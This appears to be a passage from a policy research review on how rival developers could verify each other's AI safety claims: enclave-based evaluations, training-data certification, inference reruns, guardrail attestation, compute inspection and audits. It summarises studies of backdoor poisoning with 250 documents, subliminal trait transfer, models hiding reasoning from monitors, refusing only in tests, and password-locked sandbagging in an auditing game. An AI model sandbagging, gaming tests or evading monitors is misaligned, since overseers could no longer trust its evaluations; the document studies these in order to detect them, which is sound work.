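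### Pour Demain's grey-box design

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a way to give evaluators grey-box access, meaning limited use of a model's internals without a copy of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, set out the case for secure access of this kind. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes an architecture with three parts:

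1. The model runs in an enclave, which keeps its weights from the evaluator.
2. The evaluator works through a fixed set of commands. These can record activations, steer the model, show which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses, and calculate how sensitive an answer is to small changes in the input.
3. A checkpoint at the exit restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave, because activations can themselves reveal something about the weights.

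According to the paper, the command layer still needs building and testing. A later technical brief from Pour Demain describes a trial that moved toward this by running vllm-lens, an interpretability tool from the UK AI Security Institute, inside an enclave. The model was GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights and ran on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Because GLM-5.1 is an open model, the trial tested feasibility and speed without requiring any developer to trust the setup with a secret.

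The enclave slowed the model by 5 to 7 per cent without the tool, according to *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), OpenMined's page for an event it held with Pour Demain. With the tool running, the slowdown was about 33 per cent. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) attribute most of the difference to how the tool runs the model. Both work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform.

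Software normally records the hundreds of operations needed for each token so that the GPU can replay them after a single instruction. The tool copies out activations with small pieces of code that a replay would skip, so it turns recording off. The GPU then needs a separate instruction for each operation, and the enclave delays every one. On what appears to be a different model, the enclave slowdown was 33 per cent with recording off and the tool not loaded, and only 38 per cent with the tool loaded.

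These percentages compare running the model the slow way inside an enclave with running it the same way outside one, so they understate the full slowdown. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings for the other model, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave, almost five times as long. That is still far faster than a zero-knowledge proof. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the recording only for the layers under study, which should recover much of the lost speed.

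### Who builds the probe

Building a probe requires activations from the particular model it will read. The developer has these but also has a motive to build a weak probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compared 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompts. A developer could also try 2,000 versions and present the one that raised the fewest alarms.

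The rival could instead send the enclave a recipe for making the probe:

1. The developer commits to the weights.
2. The rival sends in labelled conversations and a program that trains a probe.
3. The enclave runs the committed model on the conversations and trains the probe on the resulting activations.
4. The program sets the threshold on conversations it has held back, and measures detection and false alarms on others.
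5. The enclave runs the probe during the safety test and releases only the error rates and the number of alarms.

Hollinsworth and colleagues have made this easier by publishing their examples. Most of the labels depend only on the conversation, so a rival can use the same examples on any competent model. It could also practise on open models first, since the training settings worked well across the models Hollinsworth's team tried. The developer would still have to check that the rival's program couldn't leak any information about the weights. If the developer won't run a rival's program, people both sides trust could build the probe on its premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that some developers will give on-site evaluators deeper access than remote ones.

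A probe with good error rates on ready-made conversations may still miss this model hiding something of its own. The enclave could test for this by copying the model, training the copy to hide a goal of the rival's choosing, running the probe on it and then deleting the copy. The test would require the ability to train the model further, which Apollo Research includes in the minimum access that evaluators should get. If the probe missed the planted goal, the rival would have good reason to disregard a negative result on the original model. Detecting the goal would give the rival more reason to trust the probe, although a goal planted for a test may look different inside the model from one that emerged during months of ordinary training.

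## Certifying what a model was trained on

A developer might also support its safety claim with facts about how it made the model. It could tell the rival, for instance, that it removed texts on making weapons from the training data, so the model has less to offer a patient chemist. Four claims of this sort bear on alignment:

| Claim about training | What a rival could infer | What would make the claim false |
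|---|---|---|
| The developer left certain texts out | The model knows less about the subject | One hidden batch of those texts |
| The test questions weren't in the data | The model didn't memorise its good score | A copy or paraphrase of the questions |
| The developer didn't train the model to hide its reasoning from monitors | The written reasoning is better evidence of what the model is doing | A short spell of training against a monitor |
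| Training stayed under a computing limit | The model is probably less capable than a larger run would have made it | Extra training steps |

To certify what a model was trained on, the developer has to show that it used no data beyond what it lists. It can prove that it used the listed documents by showing that training on them produces the model, but it may have used others too. To rule that out, it has to show that the weights started as random numbers, that every later change came from the listed data, and that the final version is the model in use. Even this complete history covers only one model. To show that it didn't train another in secret, the developer would have to account for all its chips.

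### A record of the whole run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep such a history, called a training transcript, and adapted an earlier method for proving who owns a model to check it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed the idea into a set of tests and tried them on small language models. Together, the two papers suggest a procedure like this:

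1. Before training, the developer hashes every document, then hashes all the results together with a short random number. The final hash is the seed from which a public program generates the starting weights and the order of the documents.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and commits to each one.
3. Afterwards, the rival picks random segments of the run, each lasting from one checkpoint to the next.
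4. A computer that both sides trust loads the first checkpoint of each segment, trains it on the listed documents and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The seed prevents the developer from inventing a training history to fit a finished model. Otherwise, the developer could present the finished weights as its "random" starting point, or craft documents that push the weights wherever it wants. Changing a single letter in one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of everything that follows, so a false list of documents would lead to a different model.

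Floating-point rounding keeps the recomputed checkpoint from matching exactly, so Choi and colleagues accept a gap that is small relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

The computer in step 4 needs the developer's data, code and weights, so it can't belong to the rival. Shavit suggests using a small group of chips that both sides trust and that are cut off from any network. The rival would receive only hashes and results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order". A jointly guarded site built for enclave tests could presumably be used for this too.

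### Checking for memorised text

Recomputation takes a lot of computing power, so Choi and colleagues added a less demanding test that a rival can apply to every segment. It uses a model's loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a text badly. The memorisation score of a document is the average loss on texts held out of training, minus the loss on that document. If the held-out texts average 3.2 and a document scores 3.0, its memorisation score is 0.2.

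Choi and colleagues found that this score jumps just after a model trains on a document and then slowly fades. If the score for the listed documents doesn't jump at the right checkpoint, the developer probably didn't train on them at that point. The pattern appeared in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and in public models with up to a billion weights. Testing 1 per cent of the documents in each segment would take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training.

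The memorisation test detected checkpoints that the researchers had made by blending two real ones, as well as cases where a developer had skipped even a small part of its listed data. It can't detect extra documents, because the rival doesn't know which texts to try. When Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code amounting to 5 per cent of one segment, the memorisation scores looked normal. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and recomputing it exposed the addition. A developer could hide the large movement by dropping some listed documents to make room for the extra ones, but it might then fail the memorisation test. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape all their checks.

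A similar comparison could show whether a developer had trained on the rival's test questions. If the committed model predicts those questions much better than fresh ones written in the same style, it was probably trained on them. Liang and colleagues list this check among the uses of zkLLMPoT, which can prove a checkpoint's loss on a text but not how the developer trained the checkpoint. The rival doesn't need this check if it revealed its questions only after the developer committed to the model.

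### What 300 spot checks can find

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, and recomputing a false segment always exposes it, then *n* random checks will find at least one false segment with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 300 checks, that probability is 95 per cent if one segment in a hundred is false, and about 0.3 per cent if one in 100,000 is false.

Changing the number of segments doesn't reduce the share of the training a rival must repeat to find a single false one. The chance of finding it equals the share of segments the rival recomputes. Checking 300 of 100,000 segments repeats 0.3 per cent of the training and has a 0.3 per cent chance of finding the false one. With only 1,000 segments, 300 checks would have a 30 per cent chance, but they would repeat 30 per cent of the training. For a 95 per cent chance, the rival would have to repeat about 95 per cent of the training.

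Spot checks are therefore well suited to enforcing a computing limit, because a developer has to cheat on a large scale to gain much. They suit a ban on particular texts only if the model needs a lot of those texts to learn the forbidden subject. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might design its data or code to fool partial recomputation, and they list detecting this as an open research problem.

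### A backdoor from 250 documents

A model can learn some kinds of bad behaviour from very little data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest experiment so far on poisoning, which means planting harmful documents in a model's training data. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. A standard run used about 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

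With 100 such documents, the attack failed. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and wrote normally without it. The attack worked on the largest models even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training tokens.

Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did find a similar pattern for a trigger that made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. They planted it by further training two finished models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo. The trigger's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They didn't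 test whether a trigger planted in the first stage of training survives realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German.

A rival would have little chance of catching 250 undeclared documents with spot checks. Suppose the developer divides its 260 billion tokens into 100,000 segments of 2.6 million tokens each. The poisoned documents total about 420,000 tokens, so they would all fit into one segment, and a rival that checked 300 segments would have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. Souly and colleagues found that poisoning a model takes more examples when they are packed densely together, so the developer might have to use several segments. If it used ten, the chance of detection would still be only 3 per cent.

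If the developer scattered the documents instead, about 250 segments would be false, and 300 checks would have a 53 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But each false segment would contain only one extra document, making up less than 0.1 per cent of the segment, and the normal differences between chips could easily hide it when the segment was recomputed.

Making training exactly repeatable would remove this hiding place. In a June 2026 proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured the slowdown by making eight H100 chips do every addition in a fixed order while training a model with 7 billion weights. Training took 1.6 per cent longer on texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent longer on texts of 8,192 tokens. With exact repetition, any extra document would change the checkpoint, and about 1,200 checks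 would catch the scattered poison 95 per cent of the time. The poison packed into one segment would still go undetected 99 times in 100.

A developer could also put the poisoned documents on its list. The recomputation would succeed because the list is true, and the rival would have to find the poison among the listed documents. If the list contained 260 million documents, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 per cent chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones. A program at the guarded site could scan every document, but it would have to recognise the poison. Anthropic notes that defenders have some advantage over poisoners, because they can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents. But a developer that poisons its own data can hide the change or test its documents against known scanners first.

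### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of every training step would remove the gaps between spot checks and the need for a shared computer, but it would take far more computation than proving a test result. For each batch of data, the developer would have to prove that it correctly computed the model's predictions, how much each weight should change, and the updated weights. According to Liang and colleagues, a system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used had 18,000 steps, and proving that many with Kaizen would take about six months even for VGG-11.

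Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only randomly chosen parts of the run, while making the rest hard to fake:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights, the data and a private description of one training step.
2. During every step, its chips hash six sets of intermediate numbers in each layer of the model. The developer publishes the hashes as a running record.
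3. A device that the auditor has attached to the cables between the machines hashes the data passing through them.
4. The auditor picks a step and some of the numbers in it. The developer repeats the calculation and proves in zero knowledge that those numbers are right, that they match the record and, where they crossed the network, that they match what the device saw.

The device in step 3 makes it harder for the developer to publish a consistent record of a run that never happened. Each number in the record comes with a commitment that lets the developer reveal it without revealing its neighbours. The auditor checks 4,605 randomly chosen numbers from each large table, so if at least 1 per cent of a table is wrong, the chance of missing every error is about one in 10²⁰. This system is meant to prove the floating-point calculation that the chips actually did, unlike the systems that prove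 test results on a rounded copy of the model.

The experiments support only part of this design, so the title's "is possible" is a reasoned forecast. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of exact repetition and tested which ways of passing data between chips give the same result every time. They estimated the overhead of the proofs from assumptions about how fast the proof software could run. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a complete training step for a whole language model in the chips' own arithmetic. The team's first target is a model with a million weights, and they warn that failure there would force them to redesign the protocol. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres, all of which are important for today's strongest models. The team thinks a working prototype would take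 about three years.

The auditor would have to sample because proving every step would cost too much. Proving one full training step of a model with 405 billion weights would take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost around $14,000. At that rate, proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, for a model that cost about $100 million to train. The suggested programme of checks costs about $326,000 and has 10,610 challenges, only ten of which cover a whole step. Even if every challenge fell on a different step, a single falsified step would have only about an 11 per cent chance of being challenged, and most challenges would check just one operation within the step.

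A computing limit is much easier to enforce this way. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it had listed, half its steps would use unlisted documents, and seven random checks of the inputs would expose this 99 per cent of the time. If it ran more steps than it declared, the device on the cables would count too many exchanges between the machines.

### Rewards and hidden reasoning

A developer that wants to show it didn't teach its model to hide its reasoning has to show how it rewarded the model during training. Suppose a monitor reads the model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning, and the model gets a lower reward whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat. The model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat without writing down the plan. A rival would therefore want to know that the monitor's output never affected the reward.

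In principle, the developer could commit to the program that calculates the reward, and the rival could inspect it at the guarded site. But Choi and colleagues prevent invented histories by hashing the data in advance, which doesn't work for reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own answers, and those don't exist when training begins.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline a way around this. If the developer commits to the random numbers used in sampling, each answer follows exactly from the weights and those numbers, and a verifier can recompute it. They suggest starting with rewards based on a simple rule, such as whether code passes its tests. When another model sets the reward, that model needs its own training record, because it might have learned to penalize suspicious reasoning. They still list the method as an open problem, so the training claim from which a rival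 could learn most about the model's honesty is also among the hardest to certify.

### When harmless data passes on a trait

Even if the rival could check every document and reward and found nothing objectionable, the model might still have picked up bad behaviour from data that looks harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described one way this can happen, which they called subliminal learning.

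*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers like 845, 778, 982. They then trained a "student" model on the teacher's numbers, which contained no reference to the animal. The student sometimes picked up the obsession. When asked for its favourite animal, it might reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

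*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) later extended the result from numbers to ordinary prose. The teacher paraphrased texts faithfully, and the student still picked up the teacher's preference. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference. A filter for suspicious content would have removed none of these texts.

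*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless fondness for dolphins, though the effect is sensitive to the precise setup. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a similar trait more strongly than it acquires the teacher's own, so a rival that tests only for the teacher's known faults could miss what the student has learned.

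Researchers disagree about how widely the effect applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, training that adjusts all the weights may carry much less risk. But OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the results on its models depended on LoRA. Most of the evidence also comes from teachers and students that began as the same model. Results across different models are mixed, although *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites one study in which a trait passed through prose between models with different architectures.

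Attempts to clean the data have had mixed success. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tried methods that trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, and concluded that they do not work reliably. A month later, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduced STIFLE, a method that found and blocked the transfer of traits without making the student model worse at its task. The paper demonstrated subliminal learning in eight new tasks, using animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B. A developer that wanted to pass on a trait would presumably try to evade STIFLE.

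These results make the origin of training data as important as its content. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote each text and testing that model directly for bad traits. A rival would therefore ask the developer to commit to the weights of any older model that wrote training data for the new one, and to run the same safety tests on that older model. The older model may itself have learned from a still older one, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* found that a trait that reaches the first student fades only slowly over later generations. So the record would have to go back to a model that learned only from text written by people.

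## Certifying that safeguards run on every copy of the model

A developer can also limit what its model does in use, regardless of how it trained the model. Safeguards are the monitors, filters and permission checks around a running model, such as a program that reads each answer and blocks weapons advice before the user sees it. They might catch the rare requests where the model itself fails.

To reassure a rival, a developer would have to show that the model in use is the one that passed the agreed tests, that the stated safeguards handle all its traffic, and that no other copy runs without them. A tested model with a good filter is little comfort if the developer also keeps an unfiltered copy for its own laboratory.

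### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Companies' public documents don't currently show whether safeguards run on every copy of a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All nine give their models dated or numbered names, and seven publish safety figures, but none publishes information that would let an outsider confirm that the model in use today is the one in the safety report. DeepSeek, for example, has upgraded the model behind the name deepseek-chat several times since May 2024. A company can also change its filters, or how it assigns requests to models, without changing any weights. The study covered only what companies disclose, so it doesn't show how often they make such changes unannounced.

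Recomputation would give a rival better evidence. It means running a logged request through the committed model again and comparing the result with the logged answer. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed such a system to catch an intruder who has taken over a developer's server and is smuggling the weights out inside ordinary answers:

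1. A gateway logs every request and answer, along with the model version, the software version and the seed, a number that determines the random choices in the answer.
2. An isolated server picks logged answers at random, in a way that nobody can predict.
3. The server feeds each request and its answer through a trusted copy of the model, and works out which token the model would have chosen at each position.
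4. Security staff investigate if the differences are too large.

Checking a finished answer takes a single pass through the model. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this is three to ten times as efficient as generating the answer.

They assume that nobody can tamper with the log, which is reasonable when a developer is defending itself against an intruder. But a rival suspects the developer, which could omit from the log every request that a different model answered. The rival could check the answers to its own questions by sending them from an ordinary account, as with FlashProve's proofs, and then asking for a rerun. The rerun needs the weights, so it would have to happen in an enclave or a guarded room.

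### Why an honest rerun can differ

Chips round after every operation, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip processes together (the batch size). When two possible next words score almost equally, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

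*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered one request 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. The paper's own method reruns the model with the original seed and compares tokens one position at a time. Over 98 per cent of them match. Where two tokens differ, the method measures how much higher the rerun scored its own token than the original one. Rounding can easily cause a mismatch when the scores are nearly tied, but rarely when the gap is wide.

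The method could detect almost without error, within 300 tokens, that a provider had rounded the weights to four bits. Some subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Differences between chips weakened the check. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted answers from two types of Nvidia chip as honest, their standard score couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of one model's word choices, though it could when the original run and the rerun used the same type of chip.

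These experiments changed rounding, settings and random choices, but a rival would worry more about a version of the model without its safety training. On everyday requests, that version might write many of the same tokens as the original, and those matching tokens wouldn't reveal the swap. Activations reveal more than tokens do. When Karvonen and colleagues had the provider save a short fingerprint of the activations, two tokens were enough to detect the four-bit rounding.

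A rival also needs to know how often the check would wrongly flag an honest developer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports rerunning honest answers from four models. Between 0.4 and 1.75 per cent of tokens differed, and 41 to 87 per cent of answers contained at least one difference. Rinberg and colleagues had proposed a rule for labelling individual tokens as dangerous, but left open how to combine the labels over time. An alarm that sounded at the first token labelled dangerous went off in at least 98 per cent of honest runs of 250 answers.

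Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead compare the rate of answers containing suspicious differences with the rate among answers known to be honest, and add up the evidence across answers. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts. The guarantee holds only while the model, software and mix of requests stay as they were during calibration. The test caught a simple attempt to hide data in the answers after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, but it missed some slower attempts by an attacker who knew the seed.

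Better records may remove most of this noise. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that reruns matched to the last bit when they used the same chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model among chips. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the developer would need to log just one extra number for each pass through the model. Reruns did not always match with some programs for compressed weights, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

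Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. A state that distrusts American AI chips could therefore check an answer without using one. The software has reproduced a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, and it isn't yet built for speed. If it can handle much larger models, rounding differences could no longer explain a mismatch with the developer's record, so a mismatch would mean that the record was false or that something had broken.

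### Proof that a guardrail ran

Recomputing a model's answer shows which weights produced it, but not whether a filter read it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use enclaves to supply that evidence. A guardrail, in their system, is a safeguard program with public code:

1. The developer loads the guardrail into an enclave, together with a wrapper program that controls what goes into and out of the AI agent. The enclave measures both programs.
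2. The developer then loads its own agent, which stays private.
3. When the agent answers a request, the enclave signs an attestation that contains the measurement and a hash of the request and the answer.
4. The user checks the measurement against the public code, and the hash against the answer they received.

A valid attestation shows that a specific answer came from a program that included a specific guardrail. In simulated attacks, the check caught every change to the guardrail's code, the attestation or the answer, so it would also expose an unannounced update to the guardrail.

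Jin and colleagues tried the system on Amazon's cloud with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Running the guardrails and writing the answers took 25 to 38 per cent longer than without an enclave, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. Because the enclave needed more memory, the machine cost 18.5 times as much to rent, though this was still only 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent. The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, ran on an outside service, so the figures leave out the overhead of running a large model in an enclave, and the attestation can't show which weights that service used.

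Jin and colleagues warn that proof of guardrail "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". One guardrail in the experiments, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples, so the other 46 per cent could have gone through with a valid attestation. A dishonest developer can also practise getting past a guardrail whose code is public. Jin and colleagues recommend accepting proofs only for guardrails that researchers regard as the best available. Two rivals could go further by testing a guardrail together on labelled examples, so that both know its error rates before they rely on it.

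The system also depends on Amazon to measure the software correctly and protect the signing keys, so a hostile state would doubt it as much as any other attestation.

Each attestation covers one answer, so a customer who receives an attestation with every reply still can't tell whether the safeguards ran on other people's conversations. To show that the safeguards handle all traffic, the developer would have to let someone watch every connection out of the building and confirm that no answer leaves without an attestation. This check would still miss a model whose answers never leave the building.

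### A hidden 1 per cent

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer hides what 1 per cent of them are doing. Those 100 chips can perform 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 10²⁴ in about 116 days. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so 10²⁴ operations would be enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on about 2.4 trillion tokens. At a more realistic 40 per cent of the chips' top speed, the training would take about 290 days.

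Running an unguarded copy of an existing model requires far fewer chips. In Pour Demain's enclave trial, a model with about 744 billion weights ran on eight chips, which would be 0.08 per cent of this site's total. Inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 100 hidden chips, but only a 22 per cent chance if eight were hidden. They could examine every chip, since 10,000 chips fill only about 1,250 servers. But an inspection shows only what a server is running that day, and the developer could load something else the next day.

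A stolen copy would have no safeguards either. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their system would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model through its ordinary answers from about a day to more than 200 days, assuming the thief has no other route, such as carrying out a disk.

According to Baker and colleagues, the rival has to check that the models and outputs a developer declares are what the developer says they are. To detect undeclared work, the rival also has to check for unexplained activity in known data centres and for hidden data centres.

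### MIRI's low-trust design

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has published a design for checking known data centres. Cankaya presents it as a working draft in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* and asks experts to find its mistakes. The design doesn't need any chip that both sides trust. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

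1. The two sides divide the data centre into units of perhaps a few hundred chips. Each unit can communicate with the outside only through cables fitted with network taps, devices that copy the passing traffic.
2. The taps hash the traffic and send the rival only the hashes, which serve as commitments. The developer keeps the traffic and recomputes the hashes to make sure the taps send nothing else.
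3. The rival later picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer has to bring the matching traffic into an isolated room in its own building.
4. The room contains at least three computers. The developer trusts one, the rival trusts another and a third party trusts the third. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the work and looks for broken rules.
5. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree.

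The two sides have to inspect some simple parts together, such as the splitters that copy light from one glass fibre into another. They can examine these parts under a microscope, which is much easier than looking for a hidden flaw in a processor.

At a site fitted with taps, this could cover all three parts of the claim. The rerun would show whether an approved model produced the answer, and could also include the safeguard program. Traffic not accounted for by approved work would prompt an investigation, even if it came from the developer's own staff using the model.

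The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the traffic, but by the rule of three, up to about 0.1 per cent of the work could still be false after 3,000 clean checks. In Cankaya's example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day, that would be 17 million requests a day.

The design assumes that guards and sensors can stop the chips from communicating in any way that bypasses the taps. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to limit secret signals, such as radio or faint changes in the power supply, to less than about a thousand bits a second than to eliminate them. At that rate, smuggling out two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years, but the signal could still carry around 20 words a second, enough for a hidden model to answer one person's questions.

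Several other parts remain untested. Nobody has built the tamper-resistant filter that would strip hidden messages out of the traffic. It is also unclear how much of a data centre's outgoing traffic a rerun can account for, because the cables carry file transfers and maintenance traffic as well as the model's answers. The two sides would also need to agree on what to do after a mismatch, since a faulty memory chip can at first look the same as a deliberate lie.

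### RAND's six layers

Nobody can attach a tap to a data centre they don't know about. Baker and colleagues, in their paper for RAND, an American policy research institute, therefore combine taps with five other kinds of evidence:

| Layer | What it assumes | What remains unsolved or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips, which record what the chips run | Nobody in the supply chain has tampered with the chips | Checking a finished chip against its published design, and recognising disguised programs |
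| Network taps between chips | Both sides can vet the taps and guard the computers that analyse the data | Showing from the traffic that the chips ran only the declared work |
| Sensors such as power meters, combined with reruns of declared work | The power a site uses reveals how much computing it does | Predicting that figure accurately, and making tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Someone who knows about a violation will report it | How well they work when the people involved are few and loyal |
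| Interviews with staff | People can't all lie without giving something away | How often interviewers would notice a lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages or hacking can reveal a violation | How much they would find, and how to convince other countries |

The design from Baker and colleagues includes security features inside chips because these could eventually give the most precise view of what a chip is doing. Cankaya wants researchers to give much lower priority to AI chips that both sides can trust, and to rely instead on cross-checks between devices that each side trusts separately. For an agreement in the next few years, Cankaya's design looks more practical because it can use existing AI chips, but it needs a lot of new equipment around them.

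Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, but they expect that a state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their effectiveness is uncertain. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 66 per cent chance. The real figure could be much lower, because a small and loyal group could defeat whistleblower programmes and interviews at the same time.

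The six layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They might support a claim that safeguards cover a developer's mass deployment, but a claim about every copy is much harder to verify. Builders, engineers or a large power supply could give away a secret data centre with thousands of chips, but a few trusted staff could run a copy without safeguards on a single server in a locked room.

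## Models and developers that pass tests dishonestly

A rival that could account for every copy of a model would still have to decide whether to believe the model's test results. A dishonest developer can train a model to do well in tests and behave differently elsewhere. Test results can also mislead an honest developer, if ordinary training has left the model behaving differently whenever it recognises a test.

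A valid proof of a test score doesn't prevent deception by the model or its developer, because neither has to falsify the computation. If a model that can explain how to make a weapon gives a wrong answer in the test, the certificate of its low score will be genuine, but a rival can't tell from it whether the model was unable to answer correctly or withheld the answer.

### Which way the incentive points

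So far the developer has claimed that its model refuses weapons requests. It might instead claim that the model can't help with them, perhaps because it removed the relevant texts from the training data. The two claims reward different kinds of cheating:

| | "Our model cannot do X" | "Our model refuses X" |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a pass | A low score | A refusal |
| How a developer could cheat | Train the model to hide the ability, or make little effort to bring it out | Train the model to refuse only in tests |
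| How a model could mislead an honest developer | Perform below its ability | Refuse when it recognises a test and help when it doesn't |

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A developer can also cause hidden underperformance by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that a shallow attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge may only teach it to hide that knowledge.

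A developer can get a low score without changing the model by making little effort at elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that raising an AI agent's computing limit changes its measured ability, so a developer could choose a low limit. The two sides would have to agree on this limit as well as the test questions.

A claim that a model cannot do something is hard to support even when nobody suspects cheating. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It would have needed more hard tasks to establish one by testing alone. Developers still make such claims; Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The report lists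 as one limitation of this argument that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### An auditing game with five models

Taylor's team, from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether outsiders could catch sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. A blue team of the same size had to identify which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. A referee enforced the rules. The tasks covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent.

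The red team trained two of the models, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a weaker model unless their input contained a hidden password. With the password, their scores had to rise by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task, which showed that they still had the ability they were hiding. Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak only on the hacking challenges.

The other three models were honest, but the red team tried to make them look suspicious. It trained Baobab to overuse double negatives and Maple to switch languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the small model Llama-3.1-8B, padded with inactive layers as in the Hollow-LLM attack. For comparison, the blue team also had an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B that it knew to be honest.

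To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for both sandbagging models and at 50 per cent or less for every honest model, and support this with evidence that the referee could follow. In an easier practice game, it had caught one of two sandbagging models, become moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms.

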